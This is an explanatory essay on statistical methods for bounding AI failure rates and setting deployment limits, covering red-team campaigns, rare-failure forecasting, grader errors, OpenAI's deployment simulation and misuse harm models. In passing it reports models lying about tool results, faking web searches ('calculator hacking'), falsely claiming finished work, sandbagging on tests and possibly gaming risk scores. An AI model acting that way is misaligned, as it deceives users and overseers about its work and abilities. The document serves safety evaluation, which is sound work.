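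Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign by this team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because the testers choose each prompt based on earlier responses.

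The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure both. Measuring the 90% requires a model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur reports that developers almost never publish how often their testers succeed against such a model. If a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its failure provides no evidence about whether a model is safe. A failed campaign also doesn't produce a harm rate per task, but it can help show that a model lacks a capability, which matters for harms too severe to allow even once.

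### When test tasks resemble each other

Testers often write a few dozen templates and generate many tasks from each by changing names, files or wording. If the agent handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so additional versions provide less information than tasks from new templates would.

The usual correction divides the number of tasks by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of tasks per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose a test has 3,000 tasks, 50 from each of 60 templates, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 3,000 tasks are equivalent to about 278 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the deployment limit falls from 200 tasks to 18.

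Adding more tasks from the same templates hardly helps. With 60 templates and a correlation of 0.2, even a million tasks are worth no more than 300 independent ones. Spreading the original 3,000 tasks over 300 templates would make them worth about 1,070.

Kaur warns that putting this effective sample size into the formula for the bound gives only a rough guide, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. For the example above, this model gives an upper bound of about 0.46%, equivalent to 650 independent tasks. The rough method gives a higher bound here, but both bounds are several times higher than the one from the rule of three.

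A developer also can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures. It can take the value from an earlier version of the system or from a milder and more common kind of failure. If it has neither, the safest assumption is that all tasks from a template pass or fail together. The 3,000 tasks then count as 60 independent tasks, and the upper bound is about 5%.

Repeated sampling creates the same difficulty. Kaur cites the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users experience.

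When an agent works through many steps, it can also be unclear what counts as a trial. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical bounds for such agents, but warns that the bounds hold only under modelling assumptions that audits don't test, and that changing these assumptions can change the results substantially.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The rule of three uses only whether each task failed. If testers can also measure how close the system came to failing, they may be able to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a model's response to the query shows a given behaviour. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query 999 times and still give a harmful answer the next time.

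Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability P of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log P).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

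A straight line on this scale is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log P by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) for the riskiest query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −log P has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect this pattern under fairly general conditions.

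In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

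Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. In three out of four cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. They tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, and always drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Predicting failures for a chatbot that answers billions of queries may require extrapolating much further, and its users' queries may differ from the test queries.

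Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case in which the forecast consistently failed. They measured the probability that a model's response to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

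They trace such errors to three causes. The ten or so highest scores vary by chance from one test to another. The tail may curve away from a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Deployment may also contain a rare kind of query that the test missed, making the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were especially effective attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The rule of three avoids this last error if the test and deployment prompts come from the same source. If a test of 44 prompts finds no failures, a failure rate of 6.6% is still plausible, which is far above 0.32%.

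Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its risk follows the forecast more closely. In the rare-attack experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

This kind of forecast shouldn't replace p in the formula, because the upper bound has a stated confidence, whereas Jones and colleagues give a best estimate that was too low about a third of the time. The forecast can still be a reason to lower the limit, particularly if users can repeat or share a query. Someone who finds a query that works 1 time in 60 will usually succeed within about 60 attempts, even if the average query is almost harmless.

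### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

Such forecasts need an elicitation probability for each query, and estimating a small one by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show why a few samples per query are not enough in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times.

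One study used importance sampling to estimate failure rates from fewer samples. It altered the model's internal activity so that the model gave harmful answers more readily, sampled from this unsafe version, and then corrected for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

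Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly affect the probability of a harmful answer. The model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of answering one request harmfully, but a 19% chance for a paraphrase of it. A precise estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict the probability for another, and a developer still has to test many different queries. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single questions to fairly small models that don't reason before answering.

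Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also start from a less safe version of the model. They create a series of blends between the two versions, measure how often the less safe blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original. On one small model, Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to distinguish requests that the model sometimes complied with from requests that it never complied with in 100,000 attempts. This result doesn't show that the estimated rates are equally accurate, and Pernice and Aranguri note that the pattern they extrapolate may not hold elsewhere.

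*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that developers can use without access to a model's weights. It divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if 10% of prompts produce a long response, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extreme one, the probability of an extreme response is 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to those that came closest to the rare event, so it needs far fewer prompts than random sampling. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to measure excessively long responses from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

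The prompts in that study came from an artificial mathematical distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The same problem limits all of these methods as a source for p. They can measure very small probabilities for particular queries, but a harm rate per task also depends on how often users send each kind of query.

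### Failures that the grader misses

The calculations so far assume that testers notice every failure. In practice, a language model often grades the results, because people can't read tens of thousands of transcripts. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a preprint from the company Lumivate, examined an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check reported no failures. By the rule of three, this would suggest a failure rate of at most 3%, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations.

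The grading model had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But the final check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so none of these notes led to a reported failure. Testing the grading model alone would not have revealed this fault, so a developer needs to measure how many failures the whole grading process misses.

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and specificity is the share of successful tasks that it correctly passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

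true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction becomes unstable when the grader is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. It also works poorly for rare failures, because even a good grader can produce more false alarms than there are real failures. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (97% specificity). A grader with the same specificity would raise about 960 false alarms in 30,000 successful tasks.

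If people check every alarm and remove the false ones, the developer only has to correct for missed failures. The reported rate is then the true rate multiplied by the sensitivity, so the developer divides the upper bound by the sensitivity. If people checked all the alarms from the coding agent's 30,000 tasks and found no real failures, dividing by a sensitivity of 87% would raise the upper bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,700.

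The grader's sensitivity is estimated from only 70 cases. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) stresses that correcting for a grader's errors doesn't remove the uncertainty about how large those errors are. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can calculate the bounds on the reported failure rate and the sensitivity at 97.5% each. Given the 30,000 tasks, the reported rate could then be as high as 1 in 8,100, and the sensitivity could be as low as 77%. Dividing the reported rate by the sensitivity gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,300, which lowers the limit from 2,000 tasks to about 1,250.

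A developer can measure a grader's sensitivity by giving it transcripts with known failures. These failures need to resemble those that the real test could produce. Most of the failures that the ordering agent's check missed developed over several turns, such as losing track of what was in the customer's basket, so a trial with only obvious one-line errors would have greatly overstated the check's sensitivity.

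## Converting a test result into an estimate for deployment

The coding agent example has so far used a conversion factor c of 1, which assumes that the agent fails as often in real use as in the test. A developer can estimate c in four ways:

| Method | Data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting test cases | Failure rate for each type of task, and the share of each type in expected use | Each type of task fails as often in deployment as in the test |
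| Fitting past scores to past rates | Test scores and deployment rates for several earlier models | The new model follows the same relationship |
| Replaying real conversations | Recent conversations with an earlier model | Users will behave much as before, and the replay resembles the real environment |
| Expert-estimated models | Estimates of how many people attempt the harm, how often they succeed and how much damage they do | The estimates are roughly right |

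### Reweighting test cases

A test often contains a different mix of tasks from real use. Suppose 1,500 of the coding agent's 30,000 test tasks (5%) involve cleaning up old files, but the developer expects clean-up to make up 20% of users' tasks. In the same test, an earlier version of the agent deleted files without permission in 6 of the clean-up tasks and 3 of the other 28,500, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. With the mix expected in deployment, the rate would be 20% × 6/1,500 + 80% × 3/28,500, or about 8.8 in 10,000. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a c of about 2.9, which lowers the new agent's limit from 2,000 tasks to about 680.

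A developer with no earlier failures to work from can still calculate the highest possible c. Clean-up tasks are four times as common in deployment as in the test, and other tasks are slightly less common. So c is at most 4, which it would reach if every failure happened in a clean-up task.

Reweighting corrects only for differences the developer has thought to classify. If the test used tidy example folders and users' folders are full of unlabelled backups, clean-up tasks may fail more often in deployment than in the test, and changing their weight won't reveal this. Reweighting also gives no estimate for types of task the test left out.

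### Fitting past test scores to past deployment rates

A developer that has already released several models can compare how each did in a test with how often it misbehaved in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI as a comparison for a method of their own. The test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, they fitted a line to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

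log(rate in deployment) = α × log(failure rate in the test) + β

They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's deployment rate from its test rate. If α is 1, the deployment rate is a fixed fraction of the test rate, so c is the same for every model. With any other α, c depends on the test rate.

Their figures for hateful content show how much c can vary:

| Model | Failure rate in the test | Rate in deployment, per 100,000 responses | Conversion factor c |
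|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | about 1/1,030 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | about 1/420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | about 1/120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 1/150 |

All the values of c are far below 1 because ordinary users rarely send prompts as difficult as those in the test. But c varied almost ninefold across the first three models, and the fitted line predicted a rate of 18.6 for GPT-5.4, less than half the actual rate.

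The fit was worst where the test produced no failures. GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt about non-violent crime, so the predicted rate was only 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, about 16 times as high. For violent content, the predicted rate of 12.1 was close to the real rate of 13.7. Three earlier models are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns. A developer with a longer record might do better, but it would have to keep the test and the grading constant. Williams and colleagues had to recalculate GPT-5's scores because OpenAI had since changed its graders.

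### Replaying real conversations

The method that Williams and colleagues propose, deployment simulation, draws its test cases from real use. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
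4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses that show it is the forecast for deployment.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The replay covers a single response, so it doesn't capture how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Because the conversations are real, the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

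Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They used GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, to grade the conversations for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

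The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. People were already using the model by then, but the team says none of its members looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### How accurate the forecasts were

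Deployment simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three successive upgrades and nine kinds of disallowed content, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where no model failed the test, so the scores didn't change. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, with the simulation right in 8 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9.

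The forecast rates were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. The results for GPT-5.4 included some accurate forecasts and some large errors:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
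|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This happened 21 times as often as forecast. The forecast implied a lower rate than GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's.

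Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low and 7 were too high. Nine of the low forecasts missed the real rate by more than a factor of 1.5, but none of the high ones did. A developer who relied on these forecasts to set a limit would therefore have been more likely to allow too much use than too little.

The preregistered test compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable the later count of failures would be if that forecast were right. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the claim that it is more accurate. Common behaviours influence this average most. Without the category of made-up facts, where assuming no change was much closer to the truth, the simulation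 would have had the better average.

That category also contained a mistake that made the simulation look better. Williams and colleagues had registered GPT-5.2's rate as 74 instead of 267.7, and they corrected it after seeing the outcomes. Even with the mistake, the simulation's advantage was not statistically significant. The simulation was more accurate than the line fitted to Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). They don't regard this as confirmation either, because they had also corrected an error in the fitted line after seeing the outcomes.

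The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer most needs to know about large changes, but can't tell before the release which categories will have them. The developer could guard against some underestimates by taking the higher of the simulated rate and the previous model's rate. For GPT-5.4, this would have cut the largest underestimate from a factor of 21 to about 3.5, although a rule chosen in hindsight may do less well on the next release.

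To use a replay in the formula for the limit, a developer can calculate p from the replayed tasks and base c on how earlier forecasts compared with real rates. For GPT-5.4, the median ratio of the real rate to the forecast was about 1.2, which would be a reasonable c for the next model. The safety factor should cover the spread around that figure. These rates are per response, so the developer also has to convert them to rates per task.

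Replay can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the floor in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because users' conversations change after release. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors once GPT-5.4 was in use. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and conversations matched those in deployment, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the test environment. They then compared this replay with the original one, which used conversations from GPT-5.2. Both replays used the same model and environment, so the difference between their rates measured the effect of the change in conversations.

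The two errors multiply, and they can partly cancel if one makes the forecast too high and the other makes it too low. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8.

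They have since removed a difference between the software used for the replay and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they suspect was the main cause. If so, later forecasts should be better, but they have not yet published results showing this. A developer can check for the same problem before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. If the rates differ from those in real use, the developer needs to correct the replay before relying on its forecast for the new model.

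The error caused by conversations changing over time may be harder to remove. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from the whole of each deployment and now think the most recent ones would have been a better guide. They also warn that their results come from fairly similar models. A new tool or a large gain in ability could attract uses that earlier conversations don't contain.

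### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, databases and websites that may have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools. If the agent tries to delete a folder, this model generates a plausible reply, and the developer can count the attempt without losing any files.

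They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents running GPT-5.4, and used these tasks to simulate the later model GPT-5.5. To make the replies realistic, they gave the second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

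Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself produced misbehaviour rates close to those in real use, which suggests that the simulated tools introduced little error. The forecast was that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary compares that forecast with what happened, so the evidence is weaker for agents than for chat. The tasks also came only from OpenAI staff and only from cases where a full copy of the code existed, and customers may use a coding agent quite differently.

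### Using public conversations

Outside evaluators, and companies releasing their first product, have no private conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of a million conversations from people who agreed to publication and received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three of the GPT-5 models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

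Some forecasts were much less accurate than the averages suggest. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post covering more models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts were worst for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work, with errors about 37 times those for other behaviours. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all forms of misalignment, most of which belong to this group, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. The weakness is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and few resemble an agent's work.

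A model's private reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake, but outside evaluators usually can't read it either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat can therefore give a rough value of c for a chatbot, but it is a poor basis for the coding agent, whose developer would learn more from replaying its own employees' tasks.

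### From the effort of evading safeguards to expected harm

Replay doesn't suit deliberate misuse, because the people who could do serious harm are rare and will keep trying after a refusal. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) bases its estimate of harm on the effort an attacker would need. It considers attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need an AI assistant's help over several weeks to cause large-scale harm.

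The developer first hires testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many they obtain in a given time. Bans would interrupt this test, so the testers keep their accounts. The developer then adds the time a banned user would need to open a new account, which a separate team measures. The result is E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

Experts then estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful attempt (D), how long novices persist before giving up, and the probability of success after t weeks of work, p(t). The expected damage per year is:

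R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the distribution of the time novices spend on an attempt, so the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for one with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, the additional damage that the release would cause.

In this calculation, safeguards work by slowing the attacker down. Suppose a novice can use Q answers per week. Using r answers from an unprotected assistant takes r/Q weeks. Safeguards add E(r) weeks, for a total of r/Q + E(r), so the novice reaches each probability of success later and may give up before then.

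In an invented example, 20 novices make an attempt each year. Half give up after 4 weeks and half after 12. Evading the safeguards doubles the time they need, so in 12 weeks they achieve what they could in 6 with an unprotected assistant.

| Situation | Success after 4 weeks | Success after 12 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.6 |
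| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.2 |

The release adds 0.1 successes per year with safeguards and 0.5 without them. Multiplying by D gives the expected damage, which the developer can compare with a harm budget. The model replaces both p and c, since it starts from the testers' effort and ends with harm in the world.

Clymer and colleagues call their example a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The testers' effort is the only input specific to the safeguards that a developer can measure directly. The other inputs depend on capability tests and expert judgement. If the estimate of either a or D is ten times too low, the expected damage will be ten times too low as well. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make them all cautious. One is that the number of attempts is fixed, although an assistant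 that makes success more likely could lead more people to try. Another is that attempts are independent, although one published method for defeating the safeguards could help every attacker at once.

They examine that last possibility by simulating a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example values, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because each attacker still needed time to use the answers. A developer who could fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month would have acted in time. A month would be too slow for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

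The calculation also affects which kind of limit is useful. A cap on the total number of tasks does little against an attacker who needs only a few hundred answers. A cap on users reduces the expected harm only if it reduces the number of attackers with access. Releasing the assistant to 1% of users chosen at random might cut that number to roughly 1% of what it would otherwise be, but if anyone can join a waiting list, attackers may be among the first to sign up.

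### From benchmark scores to harm

Researchers have also tried to link scores on standard capability tests to harm, which would let a developer estimate a new model's risk without a new study. These mappings start from what a model can do for an attacker who already has full access to it, whereas the example by Clymer and colleagues starts from a measurement of the effort needed to defeat safeguards.

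*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts benchmark results into probabilities of success for one step of a cyberattack. Cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create and install working malware at a large company, given the hardest exercise its AI model could solve. The exercises came from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges graded by how long the fastest human team took. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They raised this to 30–35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

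The width of the last range comes largely from a disagreement about what the exercises show. The experts worked in two groups. One thought that a model able to solve such difficult problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that real attacks involve many connected problems and that isolated exercises are weak evidence about them. For an exercise that took the fastest human team about four hours, the first group's final estimates were 55–60% and the second's were 33%. The first group therefore expected about four times as much uplift over the 25% starting point. Better measurement of the model would not have settled the disagreement, because both groups worked from the same scores. Only seven experts answered every question, and the study discarded answers from two of them who had misunderstood it.

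*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from one step to a whole attack. Experts estimate a range for the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of completing every step and the damage from a success, first without AI and then with AI at each level of benchmark performance. A computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values to produce a distribution of annual damage. The result could support a claim such as "above this score, we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

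The same research group, at the non-profit SaferAI, applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) found that access to the best models of October 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine. But human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller companies. The group approached 43 experts. Nine took part, and each had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by playing five different experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

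In the ransomware scenario, which has both human and language model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human ones implied increases in total risk that could be more than ten times as large as the model's. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, increasingly so as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage and present them so that other experts can say where they disagree.

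An initial deployment limit would carry all of this uncertainty. Within weeks of releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI could compare its forecasts with what the model did, but nobody can yet check the misuse models in this way. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on damage that can be traced to AI systems. They make an exception for biological weapons, where the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk.

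## Letting the most concerning result set the limit

Developers usually run several tests before a release, and each may imply a different limit. A cautious developer can calculate a limit from every result, using that result's own upper bound p and conversion factor c, and adopt the lowest. The result behind the lowest limit is the governing result. Suppose the coding agent's developer has tested for unauthorised deletions in three ways, with a harm budget of 1 and a safety factor of 5 throughout:

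| Test | Failures | Upper bound p | Conversion factor c | Limit N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General coding tasks | 0 in 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Replay of employees' tasks | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 1,260 | 1 | 250 |
| Deliberately confusing instructions | 12 in 1,000 | 1 in 52 | 1/50 | 520 |

The agent failed most often in the test with confusing instructions. But an earlier agent had failed 50 times as often in that test as in real use, so c for that test is 1/50. After this conversion, the replay result is the most concerning, and it sets the limit at 250 tasks. The developer has to convert the results before comparing them, as toxicologists do when they identify the most sensitive species.

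When several tests measure the same harm, choosing the lowest limit is a cautious choice that the developer has to justify. If the tests had measured different harms, each with its own budget, only the lowest limit would keep the deployment within every budget.

A capability test can also set the limit. If it shows that the model can carry out an attack too severe to allow even once, the limit is zero until the developer removes a permission the attack requires or adds strong enough safeguards.

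### The argument for the lowest limit

The argument is that a limit set too low delays wider use by some weeks, and the developer can raise it later, whereas a limit set too high may cause users irreversible harm. Suppose wrongly choosing the higher of two limits is R times as bad as wrongly choosing the lower. The developer should then choose the lower limit whenever the probability that the alarming result is right exceeds 1/(R + 1). If R is 10, that threshold is about 9%.

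OpenAI's Boaz Barak reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its users. According to Fortune (2025), he couldn't say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

Delay also does harm. In *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing to release the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expects its extra safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If holding back a defensive tool does as much damage as releasing it too widely, R is 1 and the developer should follow whichever result is more likely to be right.

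Different tests miss different things. A test with tidy folders and a replay of employees' tasks, for example, leave out different parts of real use. Capability tests are especially likely to miss something. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because stronger elicitation might reveal more.

Finally, a good result on one test doesn't cancel a bad result on another if the tests cover different conditions. An agent that never deletes files in small projects may still delete them in large ones. But if both tests draw the same kinds of tasks under the same conditions, a clean result on one is evidence that the failures on the other were partly bad luck, and the developer should combine the results.

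OpenAI has used parts of this reasoning. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) applied commitments as soon as any one category of risk rose, because abilities in different fields don't improve at the same pace. OpenAI also planned to test the "worst known case" of a model, including versions trained for a particular misuse. The framework's successor, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests. If OpenAI can't overcome this with better elicitation, it may use a conservative upper bound on how the model would score without sandbagging. Neither framework tells developers to calculate a deployment limit from each test of the same harm and take the lowest, so this step is an inference.

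### Small tests and many tests

A small test can produce the lowest limit just because it gives the developer little evidence. If the developer adds a new test of 300 tasks and the agent passes them all, the limit falls from 250 tasks to 20, even though the developer knows more than before. A developer that wants a high limit therefore has a reason to avoid small tests of new conditions, even when those tests might reveal a danger.

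The remedy is more testing. After about 3,800 tasks without a failure, the new test would no longer set the limit. Until then, the low limit should stand if the test covers conditions that no other test does, since the developer has little evidence about those conditions.

To see whether a low limit reflects real danger or too little testing, the developer can also calculate a lower bound on the failure rate. This is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed. For the confusing instructions, the failure rate lies between about 1 in 145 and 1 in 52. The agent clearly has a problem with them, and more testing won't change the limit much. For the replay, the failure rate lies between 1 in 117,000 and 1 in 1,260. If the developer replayed another 24,000 tasks without a failure, the replay's limit would rise to 1,260 tasks, and the confusing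 instructions would then set the overall limit at 520 tasks.

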